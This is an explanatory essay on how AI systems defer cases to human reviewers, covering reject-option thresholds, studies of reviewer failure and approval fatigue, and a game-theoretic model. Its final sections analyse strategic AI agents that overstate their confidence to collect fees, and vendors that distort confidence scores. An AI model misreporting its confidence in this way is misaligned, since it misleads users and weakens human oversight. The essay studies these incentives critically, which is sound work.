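# Commercial pressure on how AI systems defer to humans: reassuring customers versus deferring correctly

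## What it means for an AI system to defer correctly

An AI system defers when it hands a case to a human instead of acting on its own answer. Engineers also call this escalation. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on large platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of human moderators screens the rest. The vendor of such a system can tell its customers that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or approves the system's output before it takes effect.

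An AI system defers correctly when it hands over to a person the cases where the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of human review, and only those. Displayed deferral is anything that shows customers that people review cases, whatever the review achieves. Suppose two vendors each promise that a person will review one case in five. The first vendor's product sends over the fifth of its cases where its answers are most often wrong, while the second's sends over a fifth chosen effectively at random. A customer comparing them sees the same queue, the same approval button and the same 20% on the monthly report. Nobody looks at the other 80%, so mistakes there can go unnoticed for a long time. Sales practice, pricing, insurance and purchasing rules could reward either correct or displayed deferral, and finding out which they reward requires a way to measure the difference.

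### Coverage, risk and confidence

Coverage is the share of cases a system handles without deferring, and selective risk is its error rate on that share. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) plots selective risk against coverage for several image classifiers. One of them labelled about 93.5% of the images in a standard test set correctly, so withholding its answers on a random 21% would have left its error rate at about 6.5%. When it instead withheld its answers on the roughly 21% of images where its output scores were weakest, its error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%. A buyer of the one-in-five promise presumably hopes to pay for a drop like this.

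The classifier picked those images by withholding every answer whose confidence score fell below a fixed level, called the deferral threshold. Such a score can be read as the chance that an answer is right only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its results. A calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

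A system can be well calibrated and still defer badly. One that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help choose which cases to defer because every case gets the same score. Choosing depends on ranking, which means wrong answers should get lower scores than right ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on the ranking alone and did not need the scores to be true probabilities. Roughly, ranking determines which cases go to the reviewer and calibration determines how many. A system with competence awareness can tell the cases it will get right from those it will get wrong, and uses that to decide when to defer.

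### Where the threshold belongs

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule for placing the threshold to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off under the best possible rule. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a short derivation of the threshold for agents built on language models.

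Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *R* the cost of a review, and *E* the cost of an error that nobody corrects. Assume for now that the reviewer (the person who receives the case) always gets it right. If the system acts, it costs nothing when right and *E* when wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*. If it defers, the cost is *R* whatever *p* is. Deferring is cheaper when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *E*, which rearranges to:

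*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*

The deferral threshold is therefore 1 minus the review cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should defer below 75% confidence; at ten times it should defer below 90%, and at fifty times below 98%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for a calibrated system this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. The decision depends only on whether confidence is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 80%, where it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) require a review to cost less than half as much as an error, because a coin flip gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. If a review costs more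 than that, always answering is cheaper.

The formula is awkward for anyone selling a fixed review rate. The costs depend on the customer's business, so two customers of the same product may need different thresholds and amounts of review. Figures from *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the size of the difference. The paper's model, GLiDE V1.2, assigns a probability to each candidate answer in a list, and its top answer was right 81.5% of the time on one benchmark sample. A customer whose errors cost ten times as much as a review should send every case below 90% confidence to a reviewer, which is 44% of the cases in that sample. Sending one case in five corresponds to a threshold between 60% and 70%, which suits only a customer whose errors cost about three times as much as a review.

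A quota can still be compatible with deferring correctly. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared three goals: the lowest total loss, the highest coverage under a cap on selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy of handing over the cases with the highest expected loss, and that only the cut-off differs. A vendor who promises to hand over one case in five can therefore choose the best fifth, but the promise doesn't require it.

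Which of two systems is better also depends on what errors and reviews cost. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that a system with 90% accuracy that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong is far less useful than one that answers 60% of questions with near-certainty and abstains on the rest. Per 1,000 cases, the first system lets through 100 errors, while the second needs about 400 reviews. Their claim holds if an error costs more than four times as much as a review; if it costs less than that, the system that never abstains is cheaper.

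### When the stated confidence is wrong

The derivation took *p* as known, but a real system has only an estimate of it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the effect of a constant bias in that estimate. Suppose the threshold is still 90% and an overconfident system overstates its chances of being right by 10 points. When its true chance is 82%, it reports 92% and acts, at an expected cost of 1.8 times the price of a review. It therefore defers too little. An underconfident system defers too much. If it understates its chances by 5 points, it reports 88% when its true chance is 93% and hands the case over, so the customer pays for a full review to avoid an expected loss of 0.7 times the price of one. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias in both directions, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found both biases among current models. The two probably look quite different to a customer, since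 the underconfident system comes across as careful.

A constant bias is easy to correct, because it leaves the ranking intact and an engineer who knows about it can move the threshold to compensate. Hendrickx and colleagues warn against applying Chow's rule directly when the probabilities are estimates, and recommend setting the threshold from the system's measured rates of correct and false detections. A bias that varies between kinds of cases is harder to correct. GLiDE V1.2 had a calibration error of 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge tasks, so its stated confidence was less reliable on knowledge tasks. A single threshold is suitable only if confidence is equally reliable everywhere. Where it isn't, Hendrickx and colleagues describe using separate thresholds for separate regions or recalibrating the score.

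Some errors do not lower a model's confidence score. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the inputs do not settle the answer or the model fits them badly, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn only the boundary between answers and keep no information about which inputs were typical, so they can assign high confidence to a very unusual case that lies far from that boundary. Detecting such cases requires a separate check of how far the input is from the training data.

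### Three systems compared

In a hypothetical example, an AI system faces 1,000 cases and would get 100 of them wrong. A review costs 1 and an uncorrected error costs 10, so the system should defer when its confidence is below 90%. If it never defers, the 100 errors cost the customer 1,000.

System A defers 200 cases, which contain 80 of the errors. Its reviewers make no mistakes, so they correct all 80. The customer pays 200 for the reviews and 200 for the 20 errors in the cases System A did not defer, 400 in total.

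System B also defers 200 cases, but at random. A random fifth of the cases contains about a fifth of the errors, so the reviewers, who are just as good as A's, find and correct 20 errors. The other 80 remain. The customer pays 200 for review and 800 for the remaining errors, the same 1,000 it would have paid with no deferral.

System C sends all 1,000 cases to a reviewer who corrects only 10 of the 100 errors. That comes to 1,000 for the reviews and 900 for the 90 remaining errors.

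| | No deferral | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors among reviewed cases | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | undefined |
| Cost of reviews | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cost of remaining errors | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 900 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

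A and B show the customer the same review rate. C shows the most human involvement but costs nearly twice as much as having none.

B breaks exactly even because of the chosen costs. A random case has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a perfect review of it saves 1 on average and costs 1. If an error cost 20 instead, the total would be 2,000 with no deferral, 1,800 for B and 600 for A. Random review can therefore be worthwhile when errors are expensive enough, but it wastes most of what the same reviewers could have achieved. A isn't ideal either, since a system that deferred exactly the 100 cases it was going to get wrong would cost 100.

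Real systems can choose which answers to pass to a person as well as A does, at least on benchmarks. The published figures for GLiDE V1.2 imply that, with the threshold at 80%, it would send 321 of 1,000 answers to a person, and about 151 of those would be wrong. It would keep the other 679, of which about 34 would be wrong.

### Two ways a display can fail

System B fails because the wrong cases reach the reviewer. System C does not select cases either, but it fails mainly because the reviewer does not correct the errors that arrive. With perfect reviewers, C would have cost 1,000, so the other 900 comes from poor reviewing.

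To detect bad selection, an evaluator can compare the share of errors among deferred cases with the share among all cases, a measure that Hendrickx and colleagues call rejection quality. These shares are 40% and 10% for A, but both are 10% for B, as they would be if B deferred at random. However, the measure favours deferring very little. A system that deferred only its five most obvious mistakes would score perfectly and leave 95 errors in place, so an evaluator also needs to look at coverage and selective risk.

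Whether deferring corrects an error depends on who receives the case. Early work on rejection applied a fixed penalty for handing a case over and did not model the person receiving it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that this amounts to assuming a reviewer who performs equally well on every case, and proposed "learning to defer" as the more general problem. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising non-pigmented melanoma, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer. According to Mozannar and Sontag, a system should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system is, leaving aside any penalty for asking.

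Adding the cost of the review back in gives a threshold that covers both considerations. If the reviewer would be right with probability *h*, deferring costs *R* + (1 − *h*) × *E*, and it is worth doing when:

*p* < *h* − *R*/*E*

If the reviewer is perfect, *h* is 1 and the formula reduces to Chow's. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the underlying principle that consulting an expert is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. System C's reviewer raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. If errors are spread evenly, this improvement is worth 0.1 per case, which is less than the fee of 1 per review.

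Weak reviewing can also undo the benefit of good selection. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, so even a skilled reviewer may correct few errors. Suppose System A's well-chosen 200 cases went to reviewers who, like C's, correct one error in ten. They would fix 8 of the 80 errors they saw, leaving 92 across all of A's cases. The total cost would be 1,120, more than the customer would have paid with no reviewers. At these costs, reviewing A's selection lowers the total cost only if the reviewers correct more than a quarter of the errors they see.

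## What a visible human reviewer does for trust and for accuracy

Customers can see that a product has a human reviewer, but rarely how many errors the reviewer corrects. If seeing a reviewer is enough to gain their trust, a vendor can profit from providing one who corrects almost nothing. Psychologists have measured how people react to hearing that a human is involved, and other researchers have measured whether the human makes the results more accurate.

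### Whether a reviewer raises trust

*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, imagines two hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to draw up treatment plans. Only one has doctors review the plans. Patients might prefer that hospital because they expect a doctor to catch mistakes, explain the plan, change it if they object, or answer for it if it goes wrong. Langer, Baum and Laux argue that the doctor's presence can raise trust and help AI spread even if the doctor does none of this. A doctor's approval does not make a diagnosis more accurate, and a doctor with no authority to change the plan can't act on a patient's objection.

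They say there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that human oversight reduces risk. They cite two works for the claim that people feel more comfortable with a human involved, but one of them did not find that a reviewer helped. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,050 and 1,230 people. Everyone read the same four exchanges, each with a patient's question about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or reflux and an answer that ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. The researchers told a third of the participants that the answers came from a physician, a third that they came from AI, and a third that they came from both. In the second experiment, they described the combination much as a vendor might, saying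 that a licensed doctor reviewed every response and revised it if necessary.

Adding a doctor's review to the "AI" label made no detectable difference to how people rated the advice. In the first experiment, participants rated the "human" advice as more reliable than the "AI" advice by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than the "human + AI" advice by 0.29. Empathy ratings followed the same pattern. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice labelled "AI" or "human + AI". The first experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small benefit. Participants were also judging other people's consultations instead of their own. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted the combination more after being assured that humans would remain in charge of the decision. Trust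 may therefore depend on whether a vendor promises that a doctor checks the answer or that a doctor makes the decision.

Other surveys show that people favor human professionals, which is easily mistaken for evidence that adding a human reviewer makes AI more persuasive. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administrative work. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse rather than AI, although it mattered more whether the advice matched their intuitions. An AI vendor, however, has to decide whether to add a reviewer to its AI, and Reis and colleagues found no gain from doing so.

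The effect is much larger when the people deciding whether to use a system get some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to take the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

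A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% at 5 percentiles and 68% at 2. A 2-percentile adjustment can't reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by much, but it made people about as willing to use the model as a 10-percentile adjustment did. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were also more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

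This is good evidence that a token amount of control can sell a product, which isn't always bad. Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used it and it forecast better than they did. An approval button could similarly persuade a company to adopt an AI system, which would help if the system outperforms the staff and do harm if it performs worse.

### Appearing to be in the loop

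In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human has meaningful influence over particular decisions from whether a human appears to, two questions that people usually treat as one. They name each combination of answers.

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a decision but has no power to change it |
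| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation: workers type up receipts for an app that seems to scan them | Full automation: a machine applies a simple rule and everyone knows it |

A skeuomorph is a feature of an older product that survives as decoration, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The clerk in the table works at a motor vehicle office and has to refuse an application over a technicality. Applicants naturally think a good enough argument might change the clerk's mind, but the clerk cannot make exceptions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare this to the placebo buttons on some lifts and pedestrian crossings, and to software with an artificial delay that makes it seem to be thinking.

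They expect companies and state agencies to have an incentive to use such techniques to drive adoption, because the absence of humans alienates some users. This argument does not show that any particular company acted on that incentive. Because full automation is hard to build, they add, developers also have a reason to advertise it while people do some of the work out of sight. Expensify, an app for expense reports, had contract workers transcribing receipts that customers thought software was reading. A vendor might therefore exaggerate or hide human involvement, depending on what its customers want to buy.

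The table sorts systems by who has influence, which is too coarse for many approval screens. A reviewer who can stop any action but reads none of them has authority but no effect on the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) provides a finer test. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when and how to intervene, enough self-control to follow through, and the intention to reduce the risk. The clerk lacks the power, while a programmer who approves a command without understanding it lacks the knowledge. Self-control includes staying attentive, so a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on also fails the test.

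### Accuracy with and without a reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

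Which number matters depends on what the customer would otherwise do. The first number is encouraging for a company that gives AI to its existing staff. A company deciding whether to put a reviewer over an AI system needs to compare the combination with the AI alone, and that result depends on who is better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat either alone, with an average effect of 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

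Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so adding a person to the AI made the results worse. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

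It is hard for a human reviewer to improve on a system that is more accurate than they are. Langer, Baum and Laux suppose that DocBot is right about 90% of patients and doctors about 80%. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 100 patients, DocBot is right and the doctor wrong about 18, and the reverse is true for only 8. If the doctor always insists on their own answer, the number of correct diagnoses falls from 90 to 80. To do better than DocBot, the doctor has to overrule it for more patients from the group of 8 than from the group of 18, without knowing which patients are in which group.

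These results don't show that correct deferral fails. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is closer to sending a reviewer every case than to sending only the doubtful ones. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22) but far too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The losses also came mainly from tasks where people chose between fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something showed an average gain of 0.19, though this could also have been chance.

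Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The shortfall rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments. Still, the pattern is the same in two nearly separate sets of studies, so better AI has not eliminated the shortfall. Teams that divided the work between people and AI tended to do better, although this comparison was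 exploratory.

### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent takes a series of actions on its own, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask its user to approve them. This is probably the purest form of displayed deferral, since the user repeatedly sees requests for permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention.

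The company later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether they review carefully, because an ideal reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do push back when the question seems worth their time. They also avoid the prompts by starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them.

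A better test requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers stopped 6 of the 116 it let through. Keeping the testers as a second check behind the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

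Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the classifier. It also advertised that the change lets its agent work longer without interruption, and that team and enterprise customers who use it complete about 25% more code submissions. Anthropic therefore has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

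Here commercial pressure favours less deferral. Prompts interrupt customers, who switch them off, and the vendor can sell their removal as a productivity gain. According to Anthropic's numbers, the change also improves safety, which would mean the vendor replaced a display that did little with a more effective check.

People do better when they have a complete piece of work to inspect, but they still don't do well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

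In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but these checks often could not have exposed the problem. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 5 they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Nearly all of these reviews would have looked diligent in a log of reviewer activity.

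System A's reviewers needed a one-in-four correction rate to be worth their cost. Anthropic's testers would fall well short of that rate, while the programmers would exceed it. But this comparison makes the programmers look too good, because they spent several minutes on each task and their time would cost far more than a click.

Compulsory checkpoints may not help much if people are already inclined to believe the output. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents a literature review tool that stops at several points until a researcher approves the work so far. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. These are self-reports after a short trial, so they are weaker evidence than a count of missed errors.

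### Why reviewers miss errors

Fatigue explains part of this, but reviewers can miss errors even when they are fresh. One reason is that they see the machine's answer before forming their own. In the first of the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast and could change it freely ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. Staying closer to the model improved their forecasts because the model was more accurate than they were, but the same tendency makes it harder for a reviewer to notice when the model is wrong.

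Another reason is that reliable systems give reviewers little cause to stay alert. Participants studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, people supervising a very reliable system would be likely to miss silent defects, because they would rarely see the obvious failures that make them alert.

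The reviewer's skill matters as well. In the same experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI weakens the skills it requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. A vendor's test of newly hired reviewers could therefore overstate how well they will perform after a year of approving the system's work.

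### The Cigna denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, the health insurer Cigna's automated claims process. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total.

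Patients sued Cigna, alleging that its policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that medical directors were not really reviewing the claims. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding. A California judge later ruled partly in Cigna's favour. The case was still open in August 2026, when a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reduced the number of named plaintiffs from three to two. According to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with another class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

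We cannot tell from the 1.2 seconds how many of the denials were wrong. If the software selected only claims that plainly fell outside the policy, a quick signature might have changed few outcomes. But it is hard to believe that the doctors corrected many of the software's mistakes, since they would have had no time to read a patient's records. An easy first question for a customer who is promised human review is how long the reviewers spend on each case.

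### When reviewers do catch errors

Human review can work. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at child welfare services, where staff use a risk score to help decide which cases to take further. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, results were better when staff could consider additional information and override the score. The institute adds that this is more feasible where people have training and experience making the decision without an automated system.

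Those conditions fit the rest of the evidence. Reviewers with information the system lacks can be right when it is wrong, and experienced reviewers resemble the people in the meta-analysis who outperformed the AI and gained from working with it. The condition about experience may be hard to keep, because staff who learned the job before the software arrived will eventually retire, and their successors will have learned it with the score on the screen.

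The way a system hands decisions to a person can also improve accuracy. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person picks if there are several. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks, and the reviewer only has to consider cases with more than one possible answer.

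### Reasons for a human other than accuracy

Someone might reply that accuracy is the wrong standard, because people may want a human who can hear an objection, explain a decision or take responsibility for it. Many would also want a person to deliver a grave medical prognosis, even if a machine had worked it out. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that courts protect appearances for their own sake. A judge who merely seems biased must step aside, because the public's faith in the court matters as well as the verdict.

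This is a fair reply to anyone who would judge every reviewer by error rates, but it doesn't justify a reviewer who is only for show. An objection is worth making only to someone who can change the decision. A customer who wrongly believes that a person is weighing their case may waste time appealing to someone with no power, as the applicant at the motor vehicle office does. A reviewer with no say in the decision can still offer comfort by delivering bad news kindly.

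Accountability is the most tempting of these reasons for a company, because a named reviewer gives everyone someone to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for what a system does only if they have the power to change it, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. These are three of their four conditions for effective oversight. On that view, a doctor who signs a denial after 1.2 seconds has the authority to refuse but doesn't know enough to be morally responsible.

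## Why a seller can gain by misreporting doubt: a formal account

A vendor can employ excellent reviewers and still send them the wrong cases. Customers can't easily detect this, because the vendor controls the confidence scores that determine which cases go to a person. If the vendor earns more when customers rely on its system, it has a reason to distort those scores. Economists studied the same incentive in mechanics and doctors long before companies sold AI, and game theorists have now worked out how it affects an AI system's reports of its own confidence.

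### Why buyers struggle to pay for correct deferral

A driver who collects a car from the garage can tell that it runs, but not whether it needed the new gearbox. Economists call such a repair a credence good, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that the buyer still worries after the repair and the bill.

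Deferral is a credence good too. If a system correctly defers ten cases at 80% confidence because errors would be serious, the reviewer will find that the system's own answer was right in about eight of them, and the customer might conclude that the system is too cautious. The customer learns even less from the cases the system decided itself, since usually nobody checks them.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways a seller can exploit this ignorance, and each has a counterpart in deferral. Overtreatment would mean sending a reviewer cases that did not need review, undertreatment would mean keeping cases that did, and overcharging would mean billing for a review that nobody carried out.

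They then tested four remedies in an experiment with 936 people. Liability required sellers to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability let buyers see which service they had received, so sellers could charge only for that one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The fourth remedy was competition between sellers. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability had a large effect, verifiability had a minor effect at best, and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little.

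The weak effect of verifiability is a problem for customers who rely on review logs, because they can use a log to verify that a person looked at 200 cases, but not that those were the cases that needed human review.

Paying for what the log records could even make things worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better even when good measures of output exist. Similarly, a contract that pays by the number of reviews rewards the vendor for producing reviews but not for spending money on choosing the cases well.

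Customers might instead look for a visible sign of a good vendor. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal separates good vendors from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more. An approval button costs every vendor about the same, so any premium that makes adding one worthwhile for good vendors also does so for bad ones.

By contrast, a promise to pay the customer 10 for every uncorrected error would cost System A's vendor 200 for the 20 errors left in the earlier comparison, and System B's vendor 800 for its 80. If customers paid a premium of 500 for the promise, A's vendor would gain by making it and B's would lose. This promise is another form of liability, and it works only if the customer finds the errors.

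### The rules of the Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user with a series of tasks and an AI agent that offers to do them for a fee. Before each task, the agent reports whether its chance of success is high or low, and the user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. She always succeeds when she does it herself, but it takes more effort. A low report works as deferral because it advises her to do the task herself.

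Agents differ in honesty and ability, and the user can't see either. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. A more able agent finds a larger share of tasks easy. Every agent knows its exact chance of success on each task, so a wrong report can't come from an agent misjudging its chances.

The agent earns its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. The user has to delegate a task to find out whether the agent would succeed at it. The game lasts two rounds, and after each task the user updates her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability.

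Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself takes effort she values at 5, and the fee is 2. Doing the task herself leaves her with 5. Delegating a task with success chance *p* leaves her with 10*p* − 2 on average, so she should delegate when *p* is above 0.7. This matches the earlier threshold of 1 − *R*/*E*, where *R* is 3 (her effort minus the fee) and *E* is 10 (the value lost if the task fails).

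Suppose also that every agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and that 60% of tasks are easy. If every agent is honest, the user delegates the easy tasks, which leave her with 7 each, and does the hard ones herself. She averages 6.2 per task, which is 1.2 more than she would get without an agent.

If half the agents are strategic and always claim high confidence, then out of 100 tasks, high reports cover all 60 easy ones and 20 of the 40 hard ones. The agents succeed on 64 of these 80, so a high report now means an 80% chance of success instead of 90%. That is still above 70%, so the user keeps delegating. Her average falls to 5.8 and her gain to 0.8.

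She has lost a third of the benefit even though she responded as well as anyone could. She would rather have done those 20 hard tasks herself, but knowing that half of all agents bluff doesn't show her which reports are bluffs. The strategic agent collects 2 on every task, while an honest agent averages 1.2.

### Why honest reporting unravels

In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour. Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which strategic agents report honestly in either round.

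In the final round, the agent has no reputation left to protect, so it can bluff on a hard task and earn the fee without any loss.

In the first round, by contrast, the agent still wants the user's trust. Suppose the user believes every report is honest. She then takes a high report to mean that the task was easy, and if the agent fails, she attributes the failure to the one-in-ten chance of failing an easy task. A failed bluff therefore doesn't damage her trust. If the agent truthfully gives a low report, it loses the fee and looks less able, because she learns that it found the task hard. The agent therefore gains more by bluffing, because the user trusts its reports.

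The proof excludes equilibria in which both players do worse in the final round than they would in another equilibrium. If those equilibria are allowed, the agent can still report honestly in the first round, but only where it earns the same whatever it reports.

### When a strategic agent bluffs every time

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on whether its reputation would survive a failure. The table applies the theorem to the worked example, varying only the share of easy tasks. The middle columns give the chance of success that a high report implies if strategic agents always bluff. The user delegates when that chance is above 70%.

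| Share of tasks that are easy | First round | Second round, after a success | Second round, after a failure | What a strategic agent does on hard tasks in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 75.9% | Always bluffs |
| 40% | 72.9% | 70.3% | 67.1% | Always bluffs if more than a third of its weight is on the current fee; otherwise sometimes |
| 35% | 70.7% | 67.8% | 64.9% | Always bluffs if more than half of its weight is on the current fee; otherwise sometimes |
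| 30% | 68.5% | – | – | Its report makes no difference, because the user never delegates |

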